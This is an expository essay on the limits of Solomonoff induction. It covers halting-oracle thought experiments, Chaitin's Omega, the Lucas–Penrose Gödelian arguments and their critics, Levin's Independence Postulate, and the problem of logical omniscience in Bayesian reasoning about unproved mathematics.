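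Several commenters pointed out that the description of x includes a description of P. If P is a computable distribution with a short description, the argument succeeds, but it shows only that P is not universal, and no computable distribution is universal. If P is the universal prior M, the description of x is not a program, because no program can compute the exact values of M. By the standard used to define M, x has no short description.

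Dai accepts this and thinks it shows the standard is wrong. He asks how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds x and presents it to us. If that happened, M would have given the result a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑3). One commenter draws the opposite conclusion, that an uncomputable description gives no reason to raise the probability of x.

In the 2009 discussion, Dai restated the argument in terms of dominance. For each n, let xₙ be the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below 1/(3↑↑↑n). A rival distribution P′ gives each xₙ a probability of 1/3ⁿ and divides the remaining probability among the other integers in proportion to P. For n = 2, the threshold is about one in 7.6 trillion. If x₂ occurs, P has a log loss of more than 42 bits, while P′ has a loss of about 3. If x₃ occurs, P′ loses less than 5 bits, while the number of bits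 P loses is too large for anyone to write out in decimal. No constant bounds the difference for every n, so P does not dominate P′.

This doesn't contradict the dominance bound. If P is M, then P′ is uncomputable, so no computable human could use it to make predictions. But the argument shows that M is not the best prior one can define. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, observed that other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's, so Solomonoff's is not the only one that dominates the computable distributions.

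### Relying on the box

Dai's story treats the programs in the mixture as possible worlds, and none of them describes a world with a halting oracle. The agent does much better if we treat the programs as methods of prediction. A comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes a suitable method. Before running a program, a predictor asks the aliens whether it halts. If the answer is "never", the predictor gives zero probability to the program stopping at each step. If the answer is "halts", it gives a small positive probability instead. It then mixes these forecasts with those of another method, in case the aliens are wrong. A computer can do all this because it only has to read the box's answers, so the method is in the mixture and gains weight if it predicts well.

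We can calculate how quickly this happens in a simple case. Suppose the agent sees the box's answer to each question and then learns the true answer. The rule "repeat the box's answer" starts with a weight of 2^(−40), about one in a trillion, and coin-tossing has almost all the rest. Each time the box is right, the odds in favour of the rule double.

| Confirmed answers | Odds, rule to coin-tossing | Agent's probability that the box's next answer is right |
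|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1.1 trillion | 50% |
| 30 | 1 to 1,024 | 50.05% |
| 40 | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 45 | 32 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 50 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.95% |

The rule draws level after 40 confirmed answers and moves ahead with the 41st, which takes less than two days at one question an hour. A more cautious rule that gives the box's answer a probability of 99% would also need 41 to move ahead, but one wrong answer wouldn't eliminate it. The mistake would cut its odds by a factor of 50, and about six more right answers would restore them.

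These numbers depend on coin-tossing being the main alternative. If the reporter only confirms answers of "halts", the rule "always say halts" does just as well and has a shorter program, so the box rule can't overtake it. If the reporter confirms both kinds of answer, the exact agent could consider a rule that runs the program in question while searching for a proof that it never halts, and stops when the program halts or a proof is found. Given enough time, this rule settles every question that people can confirm by running programs or by proving theorems from a fixed list of axioms. It would have no more log loss than the box rule, and the agent could not tell from the confirmed answers which of the two deserved more trust. The exact agent therefore doesn't need the box for these questions, though an approximating agent, which has no time for such searches, might find it very useful.

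### The sheet of paper

An online discussion, *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, describes a variant in which the aliens sell us a sheet of paper with a thousand binary digits. They claim that these are the first thousand bits of Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a program made of random bits halts. People verify the first few bits quickly and a few more over the next couple of generations.

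Such a sheet would be very valuable, because the first n bits of Ω settle the halting questions for all programs of up to n bits. To use them, we run all programs side by side and add 2^(−length) to a running total whenever one stops. The total rises towards Ω. Once it reaches the number given by the first n bits, no program of up to n bits that is still running can ever stop, since its contribution would push the total above Ω. (This requires programs that mark their own end.)

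The bits of Ω are also random in the strong sense that, apart from a constant, no program shorter than n bits can print the first n of them, so no program predicts them much better than coin-tossing. According to the discussion, an agent using Solomonoff induction therefore gives the next bit on the sheet a 50% chance of being correct, however many bits people have verified. But a human becomes more confident with each match, because she gives some probability to the whole sheet being correct.

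This is right only if the sheet is not part of the agent's data. Suppose the sheet is correct, and the tape contains its thousand bits followed by the same bits of Ω from a genuine halting oracle. One program in the mixture gives each of the first thousand bits a 50% chance of being 1, then predicts that the sequence will repeat. It loses 1,000 bits on the sheet and nothing afterwards. If its description takes 40 bits, the dominance bound limits the agent's loss on the whole tape to 1,040 bits. An agent that stayed at 50% throughout would lose 2,000 bits.

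The bits on the sheet are random, so the agent must lose 1,000 bits of that allowance on them, give or take a constant. That leaves at most 40 bits, plus another constant, for it to lose on all the verified bits. If that constant is small, the agent will be almost certain of the next bit after about fifty matches, as it was with the box.

A human could still be ahead early on. If she trusts the aliens enough to give the whole sheet a 10% chance of being correct before any checks, four matches raise this to 64%. The agent starts with much less weight on copying the sheet, so it needs more matches. But her lead comes from a difference in starting weights, which evidence about the aliens' honesty could reduce.

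### What could show that a box is a halting oracle

We can confirm the box's answer of "halts" by running the program, but running it can only refute an answer of "never". Whatever axioms we accept, some correct answers of "never" have no proof.

Even a perfect record could have a computable explanation. At one question an hour, people can ask 876,600 questions in a century, and a table of the right answers would pass every test. The aliens would not have to guess our questions in advance, because a box containing the first thousand bits of Ω could in principle answer every question about programs of up to a thousand bits. An ordinary computer would take an unimaginably long time to compute those answers.

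*Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), a reply to Dai's story, suggests less exotic explanations. The box might just have much more computing power than humanity, or it might use a fast method for solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Whether such a method exists is the unsolved P = NP question. According to the reply, it is much easier to imagine that P = NP than that a halting oracle exists. The reply calls for a test that a non-oracle device of this kind could not pass.

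People might at least be able to check "halts" answers without running the programs to the end. Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues proved in 2020, in a theorem known as MIP* = RE, that this is possible with two powerful devices that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate with each other. The checker sends each device a short random question and compares the replies. If the program halts, the devices can always pass. If it never halts, they pass at most half the time, whatever strategy they use, so their chance of passing twenty tests in a row is below one in a million. However, no test of this kind can confirm every correct answer of "never". Passing the test for "halts" also wouldn't show that the devices are halting oracles, because a computer with enough time could work out the right replies for any program that halts.

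Physical theory is another possible source of evidence. Shipman (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, imagines a theory in which experiments give access to uncomputable functions. If the theory passes its tests and physicists accept it, we can derive from it that a particular device solves the halting problem, just as we rely on physics when we trust an ordinary computer. Vorobey (1998) replied that we normally prove an algorithm correct independently of any device. A halting oracle has no algorithm to check this way, so trust in the device would depend entirely on the physics.

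In *On Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Taranovsky raises a more basic difficulty. He argues that we can't compare data with a theory whose predictions are uncomputable, because we would have to compute the predictions first.

### Testing predictions that no program can make

This difficulty is less serious than it looks, because a computer can sometimes test a theory without being able to derive its predictions. Kelly and Schulte (1995) prove this in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. They say a method refutes a theory with certainty if, whatever data arrive, it eventually rejects the theory when it is false and never rejects it when it is true.

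A small change to the aliens' box shows how this is possible. Suppose the box gives the exact step at which each program stops, or 0 if it never stops. No program can print the correct numbers for all programs. But if the box's answer is 4,812, a computer can run the program for 4,812 steps and check whether it stops then. If the answer is 0, the computer can keep running the program in the background and reject the box if the program ever stops. If we ask about every program in turn, we will eventually detect any wrong answer, and a genuine oracle will pass every check. In practice, some of the step numbers would be too large to write down.

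The theory in Kelly and Schulte's proof uses a similar device. Each observation comes with an extra number that helps the computer check it, though sometimes the check has to wait for later observations. The theory's predictions are much harder to derive than the answers to halting questions. They can't be defined in arithmetic, that is, using only whole numbers, addition, multiplication and logical terms such as "for every number".

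Dai's original box is harder to test because it gives only yes/no answers. Kelly and Schulte show that no computable method settles on the verdict "oracle" exactly when the stream of answers is correct. A method can at most settle on "not an oracle" for every false box and avoid settling on that verdict for a true one. One such method goes through the "halts" answers in order and waits for each program to stop. Its verdict is normally "not an oracle", but it switches briefly to "oracle" each time one stops. If the box is genuine, this happens again and again. The verdict stays at "not an oracle" if a program marked "halts" never stops, because the method waits forever, or if a program marked "never" is found to stop.

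The box that gives step numbers makes Dai's complaint precise. A person can end up with the right verdict, whether or not the box is genuine, by following the rule "believe that the box is an oracle until it makes a mistake". If the box is genuine, the exact agent's verdict is wrong forever, because the agent gives zero probability to the claim that all the box's answers are correct. The correct answers form an infinite sequence that no program can print, and M gives no weight to any single sequence of that kind.

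A prior that allows for halting oracles could fix this case, but Kelly and Schulte prove that the problem recurs. For the theory in their proof, no Bayesian agent whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic, including the exact agent, is guaranteed to have its probability approach 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false. The rule "believe it until the computer refutes it" reaches the right verdict in both cases, because a person following it can wait for later data before recognising a contradiction. A Bayesian agent must give the theory zero probability as soon as the data contradict it, and no method definable in arithmetic can always recognise that moment while remaining open to the theory if it is true.

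This result supports Dai's view that a stronger prior only moves the problem to a higher level, but how much the failure matters is less clear. Kelly and Schulte note that a Bayesian agent gives a total probability of zero to the cases in which it fails, and they leave readers to decide whether that is an adequate defence. They built their theory for the proof, and they ask whether any theory of scientific interest behaves the same way. The successful rule also requires very little of the person who follows it, since she can believe that the box is an oracle without being any better at predicting its next answer.

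### Whether belief is more than prediction

Some of Dai's critics don't think the agent needs an opinion about what the box is. One commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out that people only ever have a finite record of what the box has done, and that the universal prior gives positive probability to every finite record. On this view, believing in the box means relying on its answers, and the agent can learn to do that.

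The agent can even become almost certain that the box will agree with every report anyone ever makes, because a program that copies the box's answers into the reports has positive weight and predicts perfect agreement forever. The agent gives zero probability only to the claim that the infinite list of answers is the mathematically correct one. People can make this claim because they can define "halts" and reason about the definition, whether or not anyone reports the truth.

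The same distinction applies to the bits on the sheet that nobody will ever verify. *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* argues in the human's favor that these bits are either right or wrong, so a person who trusts a correct sheet has a more accurate belief than the agent, even if it is hard to turn this into winning bets. But after fifty matches, an agent that has seen the sheet expects all the remaining bits to match too, so it would give nearly the same answer as the human about bit 900. They still differ on whether the number printed on the sheet comes from Ω, because the agent only forecasts what will appear on the tape.

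Dai argued in 2009 that a belief need not be a number that a program can calculate. A person might believe that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where BB(100) is the most steps that any 100-state Turing machine takes before halting. She can't calculate this probability, but she can prove things about it, which may be enough to show that one choice is better than another. Demski preferred to call such beliefs incompletely specified, because the person can prove only some facts about them. Dai used the idea to construct a betting game in which he claimed that a human does better than the agent. Whether that counts as an advantage depends on how one scores predictions.

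The two sides would therefore give different advice about the aliens' offer. An agent with the weights in the table would approve the sale after about fifty confirmed answers if the authorities want to know whether the boxes give reliable answers, but it would never approve if they want to know whether the boxes are halting oracles. Dai's list of open problems includes the question of whether Solomonoff induction might be "good enough" in practice even without what we would consider correct beliefs. He was still linking to the list in November 2025, in his post *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, which suggests that he still considered these questions open.

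## The case that human mathematical insight is not computable

The dominance bound limits a mathematician's lead over the agent only if some program could produce her forecasts. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that no program can reproduce her ability to recognise certain truths of arithmetic. If they are right, the mixture may contain no program that makes her forecasts. The constant K would then be undefined, and the bound would not prevent her lead from growing indefinitely.

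### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules of inference that a program can apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing simple arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. His argument has six steps:

1. Suppose a machine can produce exactly the arithmetical truths that a mathematician can. The machine corresponds to a formal system F.
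2. From the description of F, we can construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence".
3. If F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true.
4. The mathematician sees that F is consistent. (This is the step that needs knowledge of the system's consistency.)
5. She therefore sees that G(F) is true, which the machine cannot do. This contradicts step 1.
6. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine is equivalent to her.

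Adding G(F) to the machine's axioms produces a larger system with its own Gödel sentence. A machine that automatically keeps adding such sentences still follows some finite rule, so we can construct a Gödel sentence for it too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name a specific machine and he then finds something it cannot prove.

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and the later book states it in terms of halting. Let A be a procedure that takes a program and an input, and stops only if the program never stops on that input. If all programs are numbered, one of them, program k, takes any number n and runs A on program n with input n. Given k as input, program k runs A on program k with input k. If A stopped, program k would stop too, but A stops only if program k never stops on that input. So A runs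 forever, and so does program k. We can establish this even though running A can't, but only if we know that A makes no mistakes.

### Whether she can know that the system is consistent

Without step 4, the mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the same objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

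It can be very hard to tell whether a system of axioms is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The hypothesis is a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so nobody yet knows whether it is consistent.

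The same trick works for any halting question. Take a program and add to PA the axiom that it never stops. If the program stops, PA can prove it, so the new system is inconsistent. If it never stops, the new axiom is true and the system is consistent, provided PA proves only truths. Someone who could recognise the consistency of every consistent system could therefore answer every halting question. As Koellner points out, an argument that assumes this ability already assumes its conclusion.

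Lucas's argument would also work with the weaker assumption that a person could recognise the consistency of the one system that matches her own reasoning. But Chalmers sees no reason to expect this either. The system might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain, with no list of axioms to inspect. She could reason soundly and still be unable to tell from such a long description that the reasoning it describes is sound.

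Lucas anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that a mathematician can't formally prove her own consistency, but he thinks informal reasons for believing in it are enough. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. The argument doesn't rule this out, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. Lucas replies that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the conflicting claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove any statement at all.

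This is a fair description of how mathematicians behave, but behaving this way doesn't give them the knowledge that step 4 needs. Someone who corrects the contradictions she finds may still have others she hasn't found. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary ways of thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. In the comments under *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that without a proof, neither mathematicians nor machines would be absolutely certain that a formal system is consistent. He was about 98% confident in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field. He thinks Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit only infallible procedures, so they don't prevent a machine from being as good as people or better.

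### What Gödel sentences are worth in a forecasting contest

Suppose every question in a contest is whether some program ever stops, and each program searches a formal system for a contradiction and stops only if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the right answer is "never", which is equivalent to the system's Gödel sentence. If all the systems are consistent, a very short program that always answers "never" gets every question right, so the exact agent's total loss is at most a constant. This is true even if Lucas's mathematician recognises each system's consistency by an insight that no program has.

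To get a lasting lead, a mathematician would need a list containing both consistent and inconsistent systems. She would have to tell them apart better than any program can, by a margin that keeps growing. The argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't show that anyone can do this.

Lucas reports Turing's 1950 reply to arguments of this kind, that people are fallible too and that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, and he grants that machines are undoubtedly superior in some respects. But the comparison with the universal agent is about which judges mathematical questions better. A mathematician whose thought no program could copy might still forecast no better than some program in the agent's mixture.

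### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that at least one of two things must be true: the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about polynomial equations that no human proof could settle.

Suppose an idealised mathematician, one with unlimited time and memory, proves only truths. If some machine proves exactly what she can prove, then by Gödel's theorem there is a truth that neither she nor the machine can prove. She can't disprove it either, since it is true.

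Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he did not claim to have proved it. He thought a proof might become possible once logicians resolved certain paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. Until then, he allowed that a machine might be equivalent to human mathematical intuition, as long as people either could not know which machine it was or could not know that it worked correctly.

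If the second half of the disjunction is true, there are halting questions that people can never settle. A program that searches for a solution to an equation runs forever if there is none, so some programs would never halt even though no human could prove it.

Koellner examines what can be proved about the disjunction from explicit assumptions. He uses a theory called EAT, which combines the axioms of PA with principles about truth and about what the idealised mathematician can prove. The principles are deliberately generous to Lucas and Penrose. She knows every truth of elementary logic, including those too long for anyone to read. She draws every consequence of what she knows, she is never wrong, and whenever she knows something she knows that she knows it. William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions. He and Timothy Carlson also found out which claims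 about her being a machine are compatible with them:

| Claim about the idealised mathematician | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what she can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some Turing machine does so | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that she knows does so | No (Reinhardt) |

She may therefore be equivalent to a machine, and may even know that she is, but she can't know which one. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have mistaken an argument that she can't know which machine she is equivalent to for an argument that she isn't equivalent to any. Since EAT seems to contain everything their early arguments assume, no improved version of those arguments can succeed without further assumptions. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski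 reached a similar conclusion after a detailed analysis.

For the universal agent, it matters only whether a program that matches the mathematician exists, because the prior gives such a program weight whether or not anyone can identify it. But the results show only that such a program is possible, so they leave open whether the mathematician is computable.

### Penrose's answers to his critics

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman lists several technical errors in Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem, although he too finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. For example, Penrose claimed that a consistent system stays consistent when we add its Gödel sentence. Feferman's counterexample is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent if PA is, even though the new axiom is then false. Its Gödel sentence implies that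 PA is consistent, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction.

Penrose (1996) accepts Feferman's technical corrections but says they affect none of his essential arguments. Feferman agrees that the errors do not by themselves undermine the conclusions. He objects mainly to Penrose's account of how people know that a system proves only truths. Penrose says people understand what the axioms are about and see that the axioms are true, for systems from Peano arithmetic up to set theory. Feferman finds this highly problematic for set theory, because it assumes that there is a definite totality of arbitrary sets for the axioms to describe. He adds that logicians can gain confidence in one system by proving that it is consistent if a more trustworthy system is. They can then accept the first system's Gödel sentence without claiming direct insight into what that system describes.

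Penrose also complained that most critics had overlooked his main new argument, which doesn't require the mathematician to inspect F and see that it is consistent. She supposes that her methods of proof are exactly those of F. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F proves only truths. So does F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true, though F′ cannot prove it. But she derived its truth from her methods and the assumption that she is F, and F′ contains both, so F′ should be able to prove it. She concludes from this contradiction that she is not F.

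Chalmers takes this argument more seriously, but he thinks it rejects the wrong assumption. A reasoner who is certain that her beliefs contain no contradiction can work out that believing the sentence "I do not believe this sentence" would lead her into one, so she concludes that she doesn't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so she now believes it and has contradicted herself. This reasoning doesn't assume that she is a machine. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

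Penrose replied that such paradoxes disappear if the reasoner can assert only statements that a particular program never halts. A reasoner could then judge every such statement correctly and trust its own judgements without contradiction, because the paradoxical sentence about its beliefs does not say that some program never halts. This reasoner is a halting oracle, so the example shows that trusting oneself can be consistent, but it gives no reason to think that people have the oracle's ability.

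Logicians have since tried to make the new argument precise, with mostly negative results. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory can formalise the argument straightforwardly. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner uses a richer theory of truth, DTK, in which Gödel's disjunction is still provable but neither half of it can be proved or refuted. He shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects by restricting them to statements of arithmetic, but finds that the argument remains partly inconclusive.

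### Levin's "Forbidden Information"

Even if the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail, people might have an ability that no program has, as Gödel hoped. In 1961 he wrote that new axioms keep becoming evident to mathematicians from the meaning of the concepts involved, and that a machine cannot imitate this. If the process continued without end, it might settle every clear mathematical question.

For arithmetic, the result would be a consistent completion of PA, a set of sentences that extends PA and contains every sentence of arithmetic or its negation, without contradiction. Gödel's theorem shows that no program can list such a set. Levin points out in *Forbidden Information* that this doesn't settle whether people could obtain one some other way. PA has many consistent completions, and a task with many acceptable results can be easy for a process that isn't a program. For example, no program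 can keep producing longer and longer strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but coin tosses almost always do. Fewer than one in a quadrillion 100-bit strings has a description shorter than 50 bits.

Levin describes an artificial list of axioms that no program can complete but that random choices complete consistently 99% of the time. He proves that nothing like this is possible for PA. A completion of PA gives a "yes" or "no" answer for every n-bit program, and the answer must match the program's output if it prints either word. If it prints neither, any answer will do. Levin shows that a program with access to random bits produces an acceptable list of answers for all n-bit programs with probability at most about 2^(−n), up to a constant and a slowly growing factor.

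The proof depends on mutual information, which is the number of bits we save by describing two strings together instead of separately. Two copies of one random 1,000-bit string share about 1,000 bits, while two unrelated random strings share almost none. Levin proves that any acceptable list of answers for n-bit programs shares nearly n bits with the opening digits of a certain kind of random number, such as Chaitin's Ω. A computation can't increase the information that its input has about Ω by more than a constant, and random bits contain k bits of such information with a probability of only about 2^(−k). *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) states that a sequence printed by a program shares at most about as many bits with any other sequence as there are in the program's description.

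These theorems cover programs and random processes. To extend the conclusion to everything physical, including mathematicians, Levin proposes the Independence Postulate. Let X be a sequence defined by a mathematical statement of n bits, and let Y be a sequence that can be located in the physical world with instructions of k bits. Under the postulate, X and Y share fewer than n + k + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. The bound includes k because if we searched through 2^k random strings, we would expect to find one that matched the first k or so bits of Ω by luck.

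*Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the postulate to the contents of a mathematical library. A short address locates the library and a short formula defines the list of all true sentences of arithmetic, so by the postulate the library's contents and the list share negligible information. *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (2014) concludes more generally that, if the postulate is true, no physical process can produce a consistent completion of PA.

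"Negligible" here is relative to an infinite list. If n + k + c were 500 bits, the postulate would allow a library to contain nearly 500 bits of information about Ω, about half as much as the aliens' sheet. The postulate therefore rules out unlimited human insight, but not a limited amount that would be very valuable.

The postulate allows people to be uncomputable. A sequence of coin tosses is almost certainly uncomputable, but it has almost no information about Ω, and the agent can tolerate this kind of uncomputability. Suppose a mathematician writes down her forecasts for a fixed list of halting questions before anyone knows the answers. Good forecasts would shorten the description of the correct answers, so they share information with those answers. If the postulate is true, her forecasts can shorten that description by less than n + k + c bits in total, where n is the length of a definition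 of the list of answers. Her lead over the agent therefore can't exceed this bound by more than a constant. The postulate would then give nearly the same guarantee as the dominance bound, without assuming that any program can copy her.

Levin says the postulate can't be proved. He supports it by arguing that we explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which work by fixed rules or by chance, and that neither kind can increase the information about a chosen mathematical target. A person with unlimited information of this sort would have to get it from an elementary process that has no further explanation. Levin compares the postulate to the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat.

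Penrose disagrees with Levin about physics. In the second part of *Shadows of the Mind*, he argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computation can simulate, and that explaining them will require a change to quantum theory. If such processes could supply unlimited information about halting, Levin's postulate would be false. But Penrose expects uncomputable physics in the brain mainly because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, which does not establish that people have an uncomputable ability. Levin's postulate is better supported, because it at least generalises proven results about every kind of process that present-day science uses in its explanations.

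### If some people did have uncomputable insight

Suppose nevertheless that one woman can name the digits of Ω, one after another, without a mistake. An agent that hears her answer before each forecast would soon learn to repeat it, as it would learn to rely on the aliens' box.

An agent that doesn't hear her would lose about one bit per digit, because the digits of Ω are random. If she answered halting questions instead, she would lose nothing, while the agent's loss would still grow without limit, though perhaps much more slowly. If she recorded the first 1,000 digits of Ω and then stopped, an agent with her notes could give all 1,000 but would have to guess the next one.

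## The case that ordinary Bayesian reasoning does not reach unproved mathematics

So far, the agent has had to predict what a reporter will write in answer to a mathematical question. We could instead ask how likely a mathematical statement is to be true. Standard probability theory handles this badly because it requires certainty about everything that follows from the axioms. Some critics conclude that Bayesian reasoning can't apply to unproved mathematics, while others have tried to build a version that can.

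### Why a coherent Bayesian learns nothing from a proof

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the consequences with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Because this is a mathematical fact, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has computed it. This is the assumption of logical omniscience, a problem the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950.

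The statistician Cosma Shalizi turns it into an objection in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021). In modern probability theory, a probability measures the size of a set of possible outcomes. For a coin toss, the outcomes are heads and tails. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would have to be something like mathematical worlds, each of which settles the truth of every statement. If all the worlds obey the same axioms, there are two cases:

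- **The axioms prove or refute the conjecture.** It is then true in every world or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0 from the start.
- **The conjecture is independent of the axioms.** It is then true in some worlds and false in others, so its probability can lie between 0 and 1. But every theorem is true in every world, so learning a theorem rules out nothing.

Suppose the worlds in which an independent conjecture R is true have a total probability of 0.7, and someone proves a theorem T. T already had probability 1, so the updated probability of R is P(R and T) / P(T) = 0.7/1, which is still 0.7. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, a coherent Bayesian would not have changed its probability that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. Mathematicians react differently to such news, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit they were tempted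 to become more confident.

Shalizi considers two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to give probabilities only to statements that are easy to deduce from what we know. An open conjecture then has no probability of its own, only a lower bound from the easy statements that imply it and an upper bound from those it implies. All the easy statements have probability 0 or 1, so the bounds are 0 and 1, which rule nothing out. The second is to relax the rule that lets probabilities add up over infinitely many cases. But a proof has only finitely many steps, so theorems would still have probability 1.

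Shalizi concludes that the Bayesian agent is a very bad model of a mathematician, since it never needs to prove anything. This objection shows that the standard theory gives a reasoner with limited time no way to work out how confident to be. It doesn't show that the agent would judge mathematics worse than a mathematician. The agent would be right about every decidable question, and since it would already know every theorem, newly proved ones would not change its opinion of independent sentences.

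The objection applies less directly to the exact agent, whose possible outcomes are strings of bits rather than mathematical worlds. It knows what every program prints, but it doesn't know which program's output will match the reporter's answers. So, as in the twin-prime example, even a theorem doesn't start with probability 1 on the tape.

### Degrees of belief in conjectures

Mathematicians do have degrees of belief in unproved statements. In the 1950s George Pólya studied how they form them, and described how checking examples, noticing analogies and verifying consequences make a conjecture more or less credible. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, treats Pólya as the founder of a Bayesian approach to mathematics, although Pólya never called himself a Bayesian. Pólya thought that evidence determines only whether confidence should go up or down, not by how much. Corfield hopes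 to assign numbers to these degrees of belief, and argues that this is possible only if the reasoner is not assumed to be logically omniscient.

He uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show what omniscience would require. Someone who was 50% sure that ZFC was consistent would have had to be at least 50% sure of the theorem long before Andrew Wiles proved it. The same would hold for every other provable statement of the same logical form. An omniscient mathematician could discard every false lemma without wasting time on it.

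Corfield also compares two bets at the same odds on the trillionth decimal digit of π. The first wins if the digit is anything from 0 to 8, and the second wins only if it is 9. A person who hasn't computed the digit should surely prefer the first bet. But if the digit is 9, logical omniscience requires her to prefer the second.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Corfield replies that for mathematical statements, this only shows that you can lose money to a bookmaker who knows more than you do. The same is true of bets on physics or the date of an election, and losing to someone better informed doesn't make you irrational.

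If a person isn't logically omniscient, it is unclear how consistent we should expect her probabilities to be. Corfield imagines a person who gives "91 is prime" a probability of 0.6. She should give "7 × 13 = 91" at most 0.4, but perhaps only if she has noticed that the two conflict. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a very weak standard on which a person can know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q because she has never put them together. He also suggested treating thought as an action whose benefits are weighed against the effort it takes. On this view, someone who bets on a sum without checking it, when she could check by pressing a button, makes a poor decision but doesn't break a law of probability.

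Uncertainty about logic affects the rest of science too. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein found that general relativity explained it, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known from the start what the theory implied, so the discovery could not have changed its confidence. The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience might help explain such cases. In Corfield's own example, the physicist Edward Witten used non-rigorous physical arguments to derive a formula in geometry. The formula agreed with every case that mathematicians could check rigorously, and each success made the physics behind it more credible.

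None of this provides a replacement for standard probability theory. Shalizi later found sensible remarks about conjecture and analogy in Corfield's book on the subject, but no account of which mathematical theory should be used once the assumption of omniscience is dropped. Garrabrant and colleagues find a similar gap in proposals like Hacking's, which cover how to adjust probabilities after someone proves that A implies B, but not what the probabilities should be while she only suspects it.

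### Simplicity priors on sentences

The universal prior M does not fill this gap, as Garrabrant and colleagues explain. Suppose we list the sentences of arithmetic in order, treat their truth values as a string of bits, and condition M on the axioms of PA being true. PA has infinitely many axioms, and the probability that M gives to the first n of them all being true shrinks towards 0 as n grows. If it didn't, a program with access to random bits could produce a consistent completion of PA with positive probability, which is impossible. The conditional probabilities are therefore ratios of two numbers that both shrink towards 0, and they may behave erratically.

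Haim Gaifman's 1964 definition of coherence is a better starting point. Probabilities on sentences are coherent if theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and the probabilities of two sentences that can't both be true add up to the probability that one of them is. Gaifman showed that any coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over the ways to complete the axioms. Coherence doesn't determine which distribution to use, so we can choose one that favors simplicity.

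Abram Demski proposed such a prior in 2012. We start with the axioms and draw sentences at random, with short sentences more likely. We accept each sentence if it is consistent with everything accepted so far and discard it otherwise. Continuing forever produces a theory that settles every sentence, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it.

A theorem always comes out true, because we would discard its negation. An independent sentence may come out true or false. If it has a one in a thousand chance of being the first sentence drawn, its probability is at least 1/1,000, and if its negation has the same chance, its probability is at most 999/1,000. No program can compute these probabilities exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence is consistent with those already kept. But a program can assume that each new sentence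 is consistent until it finds a contradiction, then correct itself. The probabilities are therefore limit-computable.

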